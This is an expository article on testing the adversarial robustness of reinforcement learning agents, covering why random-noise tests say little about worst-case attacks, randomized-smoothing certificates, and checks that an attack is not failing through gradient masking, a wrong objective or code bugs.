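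| Task | False events in 1% of reports | In 10% | In 50% | Missing events in 1% of reports | In 10% | In 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 1.5 | 15 | 51 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 12 |
| Keys World | 2.0 | 17 | 79 | 1.2 | 10 | 64 |
| Symbol World | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A Cookie World episode normally lasts 36 steps, so when 1% of reports are false, about 30% of episodes contain at least one false report. Only 1.5% of episodes fail, probably because most random combinations of events do not move the machine to another stage.

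In Symbol World, every failure came from collecting the wrong symbol, never from running out of time. According to Nodari, a false report does harm only if it looks like an instruction and arrives before the real one, in which case the agent competently carries out the wrong task.

Random removal was also hard for designed attacks to beat. One attack watched the agent and removed a report that appeared reliably, early and rarely. In Keys World, it caused fewer failures than random alteration did. A version that altered 35% of reports made 6% of episodes fail, while randomly altering 30% made 34% fail. A second attack did beat random removal, but it needed to see the machine's current stage. It made 4.3% of episodes fail by altering 0.8% of reports, while random removal from 1% of reports made 1.2% fail.

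More recent agents cope better with unreliable detectors. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) built agents that learn the stages of a task themselves and track the probability of being in each one, instead of assuming every detector report is correct. In the main tests, the detector for the first event in each task was right only 80% or 90% of the time. The agents still solved most tasks, while agents that learned the stages without allowing for detector errors did much worse.

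Agents still struggled with long tasks. When their detectors were right 80% of the time, they did well at visiting three places in order, somewhat worse with four and far worse with five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free examples become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer, which makes its stages harder to learn. So the agents may have failed because they learned the wrong stages, even if the detectors' reports still contained enough information to do the task.

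### Does noise training protect against structured attacks?

Noise training should help against weak attacks but not against attacks as large as the noise. Suppose an Atari agent has learned to withstand random-sign noise with $\epsilon = 0.05$, so that its action changes only if the noise's effect is more than three standard deviations from the average. If the agent's score is linear and all 28,224 inputs count equally, an attacker can produce an effect that large with $\epsilon = 3 \times 0.05 / 168$, or about 0.0009. If only 400 of them matter, the attacker needs 0.0075. Both values are much smaller than 0.05, but ordinary agents often fail at 0.001, so the training may still have helped.

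This estimate fits the older evidence, which is mixed. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, retraining with noise helped the Pong agent resist some FGSM attacks, but Inkawhich and colleagues' noise-trained agents still failed under transferred attacks.

The random filters used in *Network Randomization* also gave some protection. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.01, they reduced the loss from 38.5% to 12% on a single CoinRun level. The loss fell much less in the other two tests, from 19.5% to 15.3% on many CoinRun levels and from 53.6% to 50% in a 3D maze. These filters change whole textures instead of adding independent noise to each pixel, so the results are only indirect evidence about noise training.

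Training on the attack itself is a more direct defence. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) continued to train Pong and Breakout agents while perturbing 20%, 40%, 80% or all of their observations with FGSM. The agents at 20% and 40% got worse at first, then recovered and became more robust to later FGSM attacks, but those at 80% and 100% did not recover during the experiment.

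Ahmed's more recent results are for four robots on a grid. The table shows the percentage of robots that reached their goals under 21 disturbances, of which ten are gradient attacks and eleven are kinds or levels of random error.

| Training | No disturbance | Average of 21 disturbances | Worst of the 21 | PGD, $\epsilon = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
| Retrained afterwards to keep its choices stable under normal noise | 59.2 | 65.0 | 8.3 | not tested |
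| Trained against attacks | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Trained against attacks, then also for stability under normal noise | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 75.8 |

Training against attacks worked far better than adding stability under noise afterwards, but the comparison is not clean, because the robots in the second row had become poor at the task even without a disturbance, and those in the third row had also trained with some uniform noise. Ahmed did not train any robots on noise alone.

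The last row suggests that noise can add to the protection from training against attacks. But these robots started from an agent already trained against attacks and received another 50,000 steps of training, which included more attacks, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need a group that received the same extra training without the noise.

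## What does it show if random noise leaves the agent unharmed?

If random noise leaves an agent's average return close to normal, the result applies only to that kind of noise at that budget. It does not show that the agent is robust, because a deliberately chosen disturbance within the same budget may still ruin its performance. Surviving noise is stronger evidence when the agent has few inputs, and it can support a guarantee if the agent keeps adding noise to its own observations after the test.

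The tester should first check that the noise reached the policy by raising $\epsilon$ until the return falls. If the agent still does well when noise swamps the observation, a software error may have removed the noise, or the agent may not need its observations for the task.

### One noise result, very different worst cases

Zhang and colleagues used a method called SA-PPO to train agents to resist attacks. It takes PPO, a standard training algorithm, and adds a penalty for the largest change in action that any perturbation within the budget could cause. That change is too hard to compute exactly, so the "convex" version penalizes an upper limit on it, and the "search" version uses partly random gradient steps to look for a large change. Each row of the table describes one agent, with 50 episodes per condition.

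| Task and version | No attack | Noise | Strongest attack | Loss under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, convex | 3,704 | 3,709 | 1,224 | 67% |
| Hopper, search | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 | 60% |
| Walker2d, convex | 4,487 | 4,475 | 2,076 | 54% |
| Walker2d, search | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 | 50% |
| Humanoid, convex | 6,401 | 6,208 | 4,690 | 27% |
| Humanoid, search | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 | 8% |

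Noise changed the return of four of these agents by less than half a percent. The strongest attack reduced the same four agents' returns by 67%, 54%, 50% and 8%, so the noise test did not distinguish the most vulnerable agent in the table from the least vulnerable one.

An engineer who used noise to choose between the two Hopper agents would also have picked the one that does worse under the strongest attack. The convex agent scored about 630 points more than the other under noise, but about 180 points less under that attack. Both differences are far too large to be chance over 50 episodes.

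Two designed attacks barely hurt the convex Hopper agent either. One followed the value function and left the agent with 3,698 points, and the other moved its action as far as possible and left it with 3,443. The agent's score fell to 1,236 only when the attacker learned a separate estimate of future return and used it to choose harmful actions. SA-PPO had probably limited how far the agent's actions could move, so the attacker needed to know which small movements would reduce the return.

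### How much can 50 clean episodes tell?

Over 50 noisy episodes, the convex Hopper agent's returns had a standard deviation of only 24 points. None of 50 values can lie more than seven standard deviations from their average, so every episode earned at least 3,540 points. No episode failed, if failure means losing a large part of the return.

If the agent's true failure rate under this noise is $p$, the chance that it completes 50 independent episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^{50}$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is 5.8%, so after 50 clean episodes the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 6%. For $n$ clean episodes, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so a limit of 1% requires 300 clean episodes and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000.

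The limit applies only to episodes with the same noise distribution and range of starting conditions, not to inputs that an attacker chooses. Under the strongest attack, this agent's returns had a standard deviation of 48 points, and by the same arithmetic, every attacked episode earned less than 1,560 points. So at the same perturbation budget, the failure rate was below 6% under noise and 100% in the 50 attacked episodes.

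In the earlier example with 376 equally weighted inputs, a random draw had less than one chance in $10^{20}$ of producing half of the attacker's effect. Random noise would not produce such a perturbation in any practical number of episodes, but an attacker who can compute it can use it at every step.

### How far should a clean result change the tester's mind?

Bayes' rule shows how much the tester should learn from a clean result. Suppose that 70% of agents of some type are vulnerable to a designed attack, and that 90% of the vulnerable ones and 99% of the robust ones survive noise. Among survivors, the share of vulnerable agents is

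$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.90}{0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.3 \times 0.99} = 0.68 .$$

The probability that the agent is vulnerable falls only from 70% to 68%, because vulnerable agents survive noise almost as often as robust ones do. If the noise had harmed the agent, the probability would have risen to 96%.

The 90% in this example is invented but realistic. Sun and colleagues tested 12 robustly trained agents and found that noise barely hurt 11 of them, though the strongest attack did serious damage to all 12. Repeating the noise test also adds little evidence. An agent that survives 50 noisy episodes because its harmful inputs are rare will very probably survive the next 50 for the same reason.

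Surviving random noise is stronger evidence that an agent is robust when noise usually harms vulnerable agents. If only 20% of vulnerable agents survived noise, the same calculation would lower the probability that the agent is vulnerable from 70% to 32%. Noise is more likely to expose vulnerable agents in tasks with only a few inputs, where random draws come close to the worst case fairly often. But having few inputs doesn't guarantee this. The agents that had to cross a field using only two coordinates were unharmed by noise and still lost badly to designed attacks.

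### Failures that random testing misses

Random testing can miss serious failures even when nobody tampers with the observations. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a self-driving car for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95% confidence that the car has fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, the manufacturer would need to drive it about 300 million miles without an accident.

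The group, then at DeepMind, studied two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall. In the second, a humanoid figure had to stay standing and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The tester could choose the starting condition (the shape of the track or the figure's initial pose), and then had to run an episode to see whether the agent failed.

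The simplest way to find failures is to draw starting conditions at random until one leads to a failure. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition, so that they could test the agent on the conditions most likely to make it fail. Such a network needs many examples of failure, but the finished humanoid agent, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, failed only about once in 110,000.

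They solved this by training the predictor on episodes already recorded from weaker versions of the same agent. An agent fails much more often earlier in training and when it adds random exploration to its actions. The predictor's inputs were the starting condition, how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, the amount of exploration. To search for a failure, the tester draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with fresh candidates until the agent fails.

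The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median of five agents with the range in brackets.

| Task | Random starting conditions | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the humanoid, random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, more than the agent's entire training. The guided search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. Selecting more strictly, from ten times as many candidate poses per episode, cut the median search from 33 episodes to 11.

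The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to how the final agent fails. Suppose the probability of failure is the product of two factors, one for the difficulty of the starting condition and one for the weakness of the agent. The predictor can then learn the first factor from weak agents. Even if it badly misjudges the second, the search is unaffected because the ranking of starting conditions stays the same. But if training has removed all the old kinds of failure and left a new one, the predictor has no examples of it to learn from.

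A simpler search has the same limitation. It reruns the starting conditions that caused failures during training, beginning with the most recent. On the humanoid it needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but for one of the five agents it found none, and the testers had to return to random search. That agent had apparently learned to handle the poses it had failed on, but still failed from others.

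The predictor can also speed up estimates of the overall failure rate. The tester accepts risky starting conditions more often than safe ones, then weights each failure in inverse proportion to its starting condition's chance of acceptance. If one pose has a 20% chance of acceptance and another has a 2% chance, a failure from the second counts ten times as much. This weighting keeps the estimate right on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as every starting condition that can lead to failure has some chance of acceptance. This method needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to come within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000.

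Random testing was also poor at choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at different points in training. In the random tests, 36 of the 50 never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The guided method found an agent that failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. The failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so taking the last version would not have worked.

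These experiments searched over starting conditions, not perturbations, and the agent could meet every one of those conditions in ordinary use. They therefore show that random testing can miss failures that need no attacker. A noise test that draws its starting conditions at random has the same weakness. A tester could reduce it by starting some of the runs from conditions that a predictor rates as risky.

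### From changed actions to a distance

A noise test is more informative if the tester checks the agent's actions as well as its return. The tester makes a thousand copies of an observation recorded during an episode, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, and counts how often the policy's preferred action changes. This needs no further steps in the environment, so repeating it for many observations takes little compute. For continuous actions, the tester can count changes larger than a chosen tolerance.

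The share of changed actions gives an estimate of the distance to the nearest observation at which the action changes. Suppose that the boundary between two actions is flat and lies at a distance $r$ from the observation. Only the part of the noise that points toward the boundary matters, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the same as the noise on each input. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, the share of draws that cross the boundary is $q = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$. Solving for the distance gives

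$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

This formula comes from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to image classifiers. If noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes the label in 1% of draws, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the length of the noise. A typical draw has a length of 0.17 with 3 inputs and 5.5 with 3,072 inputs, and the latter is about 24 times the distance to the error.

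Because $r$ measures the total length of the perturbation, the tester has to convert it before comparing it with a per-input budget. Changing all $d$ inputs by $\epsilon$ produces a perturbation of length $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so a budget of $r/\sqrt d$ may be enough. Suppose noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ changes a Pong agent's action in 1% of draws. Then $r$ is about 0.12, and with 28,224 equally weighted inputs an attacker needs a budget of only 0.0007, close to the 0.001 at which FGSM did so much damage to early Atari agents.

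If the action never changes in $m$ draws, the tester can be 95% confident that $q$ is below about $3/m$, and the formula converts this bound into a minimum distance to the boundary. The next table shows the largest budget within which no perturbation could change the action if the boundary is flat and at least that far away, whatever the weights of the inputs.

| Inputs ($d$) | After 1,000 draws without a change | After a million |
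|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.4\sigma$ | $2.3\sigma$ |
| 11 | $0.83\sigma$ | $1.4\sigma$ |
| 376 | $0.14\sigma$ | $0.23\sigma$ |
| 28,224 | $0.016\sigma$ | $0.027\sigma$ |

With four inputs, a thousand random draws support the claim that the action withstands any attack about as large as the noise. With stacked Atari frames, they support it only for attacks about a sixtieth as large as the noise. Taking a thousand times as many draws would increase that attack size by a factor of only 1.6.

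All of this depends on the boundary being nearly flat. Ford and colleagues checked this for several classifiers by comparing the noise level that caused 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For most images, the distance was close to what a flat boundary would predict. The prediction was furthest off for a classifier trained against attacks, whose nearest errors were farther away than its performance in noise suggested.

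The estimate can be badly wrong for a single input. For one photograph of a panda, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws, which implies an error at a distance of 0.25. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.19, but an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The 0.1% counted only poodle labels, so the estimate didn't account for other errors. For an agent, the tester should count changes to any harmful action, but the noise may still miss the region that contains the nearest one.

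A related result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for boundaries of any shape. If a share $q < 1/2$ of noisy inputs are errors, then at least half of the noisy inputs lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ of an error. Frequent failures under noise therefore prove that other failures are nearby, but an absence of failures doesn't prove that errors are far away, because a harmful region may lie right beside the true observation and be so small that random noise rarely lands in it.

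### Keeping the noise in the agent

A noise test can lead to a guarantee if the noise becomes part of the agent. This approach, called randomized smoothing, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy receives it, during both testing and deployment. An attacker can still shift the observation, but the policy receives the shifted observation plus noise.

The guarantee works because a small shift barely changes the distribution of noisy observations. Without an attack, the policy's inputs form a cloud around the true observation. An attack shifts the whole cloud, but if the shift is much smaller than $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely. The policy must therefore do on most of the new cloud whatever it does on most of the old one. A tiny harmful region beside the true observation has little effect, because the noisy observation rarely lands in it,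 with or without the attack.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a guarantee of this kind for classifiers. With two labels, if the noisy classifier chooses one of them with probability $p$, that label stays the more likely one under any shift shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. This is the same distance as in Ford and colleagues' formula, with $p = 1-q$. The distance is an estimate for the original classifier, because it assumes a flat boundary, but it is guaranteed for the smoothed classifier because a flat boundary is the worst case.

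An agent needs a different proof from a classifier, as Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) explain in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's first action may reveal something about the noise it received, and the attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation. The later noisy observations then no longer follow a simple shifted distribution, so the proof for classifiers does not apply.

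Kumar and colleagues first showed that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. Because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, only the length of the perturbation matters in the worst case. This let them replace, step by step, any attack that reacts to the agent with one that puts its whole perturbation budget into a single number in the first observation, which leaves only one shifted bell curve to consider.

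Let $p$ be the probability that the smoothed agent succeeds when nobody attacks it, and let $B$ be the total length of the attack, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes in the episode. Under any attack of that length, the agent succeeds with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big).$$

Success can mean winning a game or earning more than a chosen return. The tester measures $p$ by running the policy with unclipped Gaussian noise, as in a Gaussian noise test. The same episodes therefore provide a certificate for the smoothed policy, although they provide little evidence about the original policy's worst case. The next table shows the guaranteed success rate after a test without failures, using the 95% limit on the failure rate.

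| Clean episodes in the test | No attack | $B = \sigma$ | $B = 2\sigma$ | $B = 3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94% | 72% | 33% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 99% | 92% | 67% |

Here extra episodes do say more about chosen inputs, because the certificate rules out the possibility that a small shift has a large effect.

The weak point is that $B$ covers the entire episode. An attacker who changes all 11 of Hopper's readings by $\epsilon$ for 1,000 steps uses a total of $\epsilon\sqrt{11{,}000}$, or about $105\epsilon$. To keep $B$ no larger than the noise level $\sigma$, $\epsilon$ must be below about 1% of $\sigma$. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale with the length of the game, and their main test on Pong used a version that ended after one point, typically about 100 steps.

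They also tested CartPole, the Atari game Freeway and Mountain Car, in which a car must build up enough speed to climb a hill. They trained the agents with noise, since smoothing is useful only if the agent can do its task with noisy observations. Each certificate used 10,000 episodes. On Pong and CartPole, the guaranteed average return of the smoothed agents was higher than the return ordinary agents earned under an attack.

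Other methods certify different quantities. *CROP* (2021) gives a lower limit on the average return under attack, or on a chosen percentile such as the median. Another version of it smooths each state separately and gives an absolute lower limit on the return. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computes a limit on the average return directly by optimization, whereas Kumar and colleagues build their limit from the probabilities of exceeding each possible score.

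### Bracketing the worst case

A certificate gives a lower bound on the agent's worst-case return, and a noise test gives an upper bound, because the optimal adversary reduces the average return at least as much as noise within the same budget. The worst-case return lies between these bounds if both apply to the same policy and budget and account for sampling error.

For agents that choose from a list of actions, Zhang and colleagues obtained certificates without smoothing. They calculated limits on the network's outputs and used them to show that, at many steps, no perturbation within the budget could change the chosen action. With a budget of 1/255, this covered every action of their robustly trained Pong agent in the test episodes, so its return of +21 was guaranteed from those starting conditions, and the upper and lower limits on its return coincide.

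The guarantee weakens quickly when some actions remain uncertain. On another Atari game, RoadRunner, the method certified only 47.5% of actions. At each uncertain step, the tester has to follow every action the attacker might cause, and 20 such steps with two possible actions each give about a million paths.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes both the full search and a shortcut. The full search gives a true lower limit on the agent's return if the policy and the environment involve no randomness. The shortcut follows a single path, always taking the action that the agent rates lowest among those the attacker could cause. It is fast, but it can miss the worst case because the lowest-rated action at one step need not lead to the lowest return. In a small test on Freeway, the shortcut matched the full search at three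 of five attack budgets. At the other two, it matched in 37 of 40 episodes and overestimated the lowest return in the remaining three.

On RoadRunner, the shortcut gave very different results for two agents that scored almost the same under PGD. One, from Zhang and colleagues, scored 44,300 under PGD but 0 by the shortcut. The other, trained by Oikarinen and colleagues, scored 44,445 under PGD and 45,770 by the shortcut. The zero shows that a good score under one attack had left the first agent's worst case almost entirely unknown. It does not prove that the agent is vulnerable, because the calculated limits may include actions that no real perturbation can cause.

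A smoothed agent's own noise is part of its policy, so the upper limit on its worst-case win rate has to come from a further random attack. Suppose an agent wins 99% of one-point Pong games with its own noise. Against an attack of total length $2\sigma$, the certificate guarantees a win rate of at least 63%. A random attack of the same length, spread over 100 new frames of 7,056 pixels each, changes every pixel by only about $0.0024\sigma$ and would leave the win rate near 99%. The worst-case win rate then lies between 63% and 99%.

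A stronger attack can lower the top of such a range. Kumar and colleagues tried one on their smoothed agents, and it did much less damage than the certificates allowed. They could not tell whether the certificates were too conservative or the attack was too weak.

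## What if a structured attack does no better than noise?

A structured attack that does no better than noise is usually weak. The optimal adversary would do far more damage than noise to most agents with many inputs, and an attack can fall short of that optimum for many ordinary reasons.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents trained without any defence, three with PPO and five with DDPG, another algorithm for continuous actions. On four of the eight, at least one of two designed attacks did no measurably more damage than noise (the difference was less than two standard errors over 50 episodes). All four were still vulnerable, since another attack with the same budget reduced each agent's return by between 58% and 91%.

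### Two attacks that suggested safety

One of the four was the ordinary PPO agent on Walker2d, with a budget of 0.05:

| Disturbance | What it looks for | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4,620 | 38 |
| Noise | Nothing | 4,480 | 465 |
| Critic attack | An observation that the agent's own value estimate rates poorly | 4,589 | 12 |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | The largest change of action | 4,469 | 716 |
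| Robust Sarsa | An action that a newly learned value estimate rates poorly | 914 | 54 |

A tester who had stopped after the critic and MAD attacks would have concluded that the agent was safe at this budget.

A critic is a network that estimates future return, and many algorithms train one alongside the policy. Some critics estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Others estimate only $V(s)$, the value of being in state $s$ if the agent carries on as usual. The critic attack needs the first kind. It searches for the false observation $\hat s$ that minimizes

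$$Q\big(s, \pi(\hat s)\big),$$

which is the value, in the true state $s$, of the action the agent takes when it sees $\hat s$. PPO trains only $V$, so Zhang and colleagues had to minimize $V(\hat s)$ instead, which ignores the state the agent is really in.

The MAD attack needs no critic. For a policy with continuous actions, it maximizes

$$\big(\pi(s) - \pi(\hat s)\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\pi(s) - \pi(\hat s)\big),$$

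where $\pi(s)$ is now the policy's average action and $\Sigma$ describes how much the policy randomly varies its actions. This is the squared change in the torques, with more weight on torques that the policy normally varies little. On Humanoid the attack cut an ordinary agent's return from 5,271 to 1,140, but the Walker2d agent mostly kept walking.

### How Robust Sarsa repairs the critic attack

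Robust Sarsa replaces the agent's critic with one that the attacker trains for the purpose. The name comes from Sarsa, an older method that learns from sequences of state, action, reward, state and action. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Run the finished agent without interference and record each state $s$, action $a$ and reward $r$, along with the next state $s'$ and action $a'$.
2. Train a new network so that $Q(s,a)$ is close to $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of what follows.
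3. During this training, penalize the largest change in $Q$ that a small change in the action could cause. Start with very small changes and gradually allow larger ones.
4. Attack the agent by following the gradient of $Q(s, \pi(\hat s))$ downhill. Keep the true state $s$ fixed in the first position, and keep $\hat s$ within the budget.
5. Repeat the training with several weights on the penalty, and use the network that lowers the agent's return most.

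Steps 1 and 2 give the attacker the right quantity, and the penalty in step 3 deals with poor estimates of it. A network can fit the recorded data well and still have sharp dips in its value estimates next to the agent's usual actions, where the data probably contains few examples. An attacker who follows the gradient into such a dip finds an action with a very low estimated value that does no real harm.

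Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack without the penalty, which separates the effects of the two repairs. On Walker2d, the new $Q$ network alone lowered the return to 2,225, and adding the penalty lowered it to 914. On Hopper, the return without the penalty was 2,757, close to the 2,915 under noise, and adding the penalty lowered it to 779. But on Humanoid the penalty weakened the attack, raising the return from 716 to 1,036.

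### When the attack has the wrong aim

An attack can fail because its objective is wrong or because its search doesn't optimize that objective well. The tester can find out which by measuring the objective, such as the change in action, under both the attack and noise. If the attack does far better than noise on the objective but the return is no lower than under noise, the objective is wrong. If noise does as well on the objective, the search has failed, as it probably had in *SAJA*.

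The attack may be optimising the wrong quantity. In that case, it makes steady progress on its objective while the return barely changes, even for agents with no defence. Zhang and colleagues' Walker2d results show why an undefended agent is a necessary control. The critic attack cost their ordinary agent less than 1% of its return, so it is little evidence for the defence that one of their robustly trained agents averaged 5,019 points under the same attack and 4,912 without interference.

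**A poor critic.** An attack can use the right quantity and still fail because the critic estimates it badly. On a pendulum-balancing task, one DDPG agent kept all 1,000 points under an attack that used its own $Q$ critic. It also kept 1,000 under noise, MAD, Sarsa without the penalty, and an attack that mixed the objectives of Robust Sarsa and MAD. Robust Sarsa by itself cut the return to 92. The typical symptom of a poor critic is that the damage changes greatly when the tester retrains the critic with different settings. In a simulator, the tester can also check the critic directly by forcing the agent to take an unusual action, letting it continue normally, and comparing the return with the critic's prediction.

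A structured attack can move the agent's actions much further than noise does and still leave the agent able to do its task. This can happen when the attack is short-sighted and steers the agent away from the states where a wrong action would do the most harm.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that Robust Sarsa and the critic attack share a limitation. Both rate an action by what would follow if the attack then stopped, although it will continue. The paper's two-stage attack instead trains a separate policy to earn the lowest possible return, then perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim imitates that policy. Another PPO agent on Hopper scored 2,808 points under Robust Sarsa, about the same as the 2,850 it scored under noise, but only 112 under the two-stage attack. So even though Robust Sarsa exposed the Walker2d agent,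 it can wrongly suggest that a different agent is safe.

### When the search fails

A policy's gradients can mislead an attacker even when harmful inputs exist, an effect called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

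In the first of the three forms they describe, the gradient is missing or wrong. Suppose a robot rounds its height reading to the nearest centimetre before the policy uses it. A tiny change in the reading almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and FGSM does not change the reading. Uniform noise of up to 1.2 centimetres changes the rounded value 58% of the time, so noise can beat the gradient attack. The remedy is to keep the rounding when running the policy but ignore it when calculating the gradient.

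In the second form, the agent uses random numbers, as a smoothed policy does, so the gradient from one draw poorly predicts the gradient from the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws. In the third form, the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control over a very long computation, and the attacker has to rewrite the problem to avoid that computation.

Masking can also arise by accident. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that training against a weak attack such as FGSM can cause it. This may have happened to the Pong agent that researchers retrained on FGSM in 2017.

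The usual symptoms of unusable gradients are that attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, or that one large step beats many small ones. The second symptom is less reliable for agents than for classifiers. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations* tested an attack that makes the agent's preferred action less likely, against a DQN agent on Space Invaders. The agent scored 80 points when the attack took one step and 172 when it took ten, which is not clearly below the 217 it scored under noise. But the same agent scored 0 when the attack took ten steps toward the two-stage attack's target policy, so its gradients were usable and the first ten-step attack probably had the wrong objective.

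The gradient of the MAD objective is zero at the true observation, because the change in action is at its minimum of zero there. An attack that starts from that point and only follows the gradient never moves, so the perturbation stays at zero and the agent's return is the same as without an attack. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise at each step.

The attack may have taken **too few steps**. If each step covers a hundredth of the budget, ten steps can use at most a tenth of it. A sign of this is that the objective is still improving when the attack stops. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that raises a warning if at least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. The paper cites two defences for image classifiers whose developers tested them with only seven and ten steps of PGD.

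Pintor and colleagues also found a mistake in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). The code returned the last perturbation the search reached, even if that one failed and an earlier one had succeeded. The error shows up in the log as a successful perturbation partway through the search and a failure at the end. The fix is to keep the best perturbation found so far. Code for attacking agents can contain other errors, such as calculating a perturbation in normalized units and adding it to the raw readings.

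### Checking the attack

Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. both recommend random sampling as a check on gradient attacks. Pintor et al. later added automatic warnings, partly because developers had neglected the earlier advice. They note that 13 defences published after the 2019 guidelines still had faulty evaluations.

This guidance is mainly about classifiers, but most of it carries over to agents. A tester who finds a tie can work through five checks:

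1. **Raise the budget until any attack must succeed.** With pixels between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every screen a uniform gray. A Pong agent that sees only gray should lose nearly every point, and the tester can confirm this by showing it gray screens. If the designed attack still leaves the agent winning at that budget, the attack is faulty.
2. **Add steps and restarts.** Doubling the number of steps should make almost no difference, and neither should starting the search from ten random points within the budget. When Zhang and colleagues went from 10 steps to 50 against their robust agent on the Atari game RoadRunner, its return went from 44,732 to 44,678, a tiny change next to the spread between episodes.
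3. **Compare with random search.** Take about a hundred recorded observations, draw at least 100,000 random perturbations of each within the budget, and compare the best of them with the designed attack on the same objective. Random search should not win.
4. **Try an attack that needs no gradients.** It can estimate the gradient by changing the inputs slightly and running the policy again. With Walker2d's 17 inputs, 18 runs give one estimate. If it beats the gradient attack on the same objective, the policy is probably masking its gradients.
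5. **Test on an agent known to be weak.** Zhang and colleagues have released their trained agents. An attack that leaves their ordinary Walker2d agent with about 4,500 points at a budget of 0.05 is too weak to show that another agent is safe.

The interpretation of the third check depends on the number of inputs. Walker2d has only 131,072 possible sign patterns, so the best of 100,000 random ones should come close to the best possible if the objective is roughly linear. A tie between the gradient attack and random search is then normal, and the attack is suspect only if it does worse. On stacked Atari frames, 100,000 draws would reach only about 3% of the worst case, so even a tie would strongly suggest that the gradient attack had failed.

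The fourth check is that both attacks use the same objective. Otherwise, the attack without gradients may do better because its objective is better, which is probably why the search over 32 candidates won in Venkatesh and colleagues' field-crossing task.

Checks 2 to 4 test the search, so they would probably have missed the critic attack's fault on Walker2d, which was that it minimized the wrong value. The fifth check would have revealed the fault, because that agent had no defence and still lost almost no return. An attack that passes all five checks can still miss a weakness. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and Pintor and colleagues say that a test without warnings does not rule out a stronger attack. The tester should also try attacks with different aims, such as Robust Sarsa and the two-stage attack, and judge the agent by its lowest return.

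### When the tie is real

If a structured attack does no better than noise and a certificate covers every action, the agent must be robust to attacks within the certified bound. This was the case in the test episodes of Zhang and colleagues' most robust Pong and Freeway agents. Another of their Pong agents also kept all 21 points under ten steps of PGD, but the certification method could not certify any of its actions. That agent may be just as robust, but its score under PGD isn't proof.

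A tie is also plausible when only a few inputs matter, as on CartPole, which has four. But the pendulum agent also had four inputs, and its ties with noise were false. With so few inputs, the tester can search almost exhaustively. Trying ten values for each of four inputs gives 10,000 candidate observations per step, and the tester can keep the one that leads to the worst action. A tie between noise and this search is much better evidence than a tie between noise and PGD, provided the tester can reliably estimate how bad each action is.

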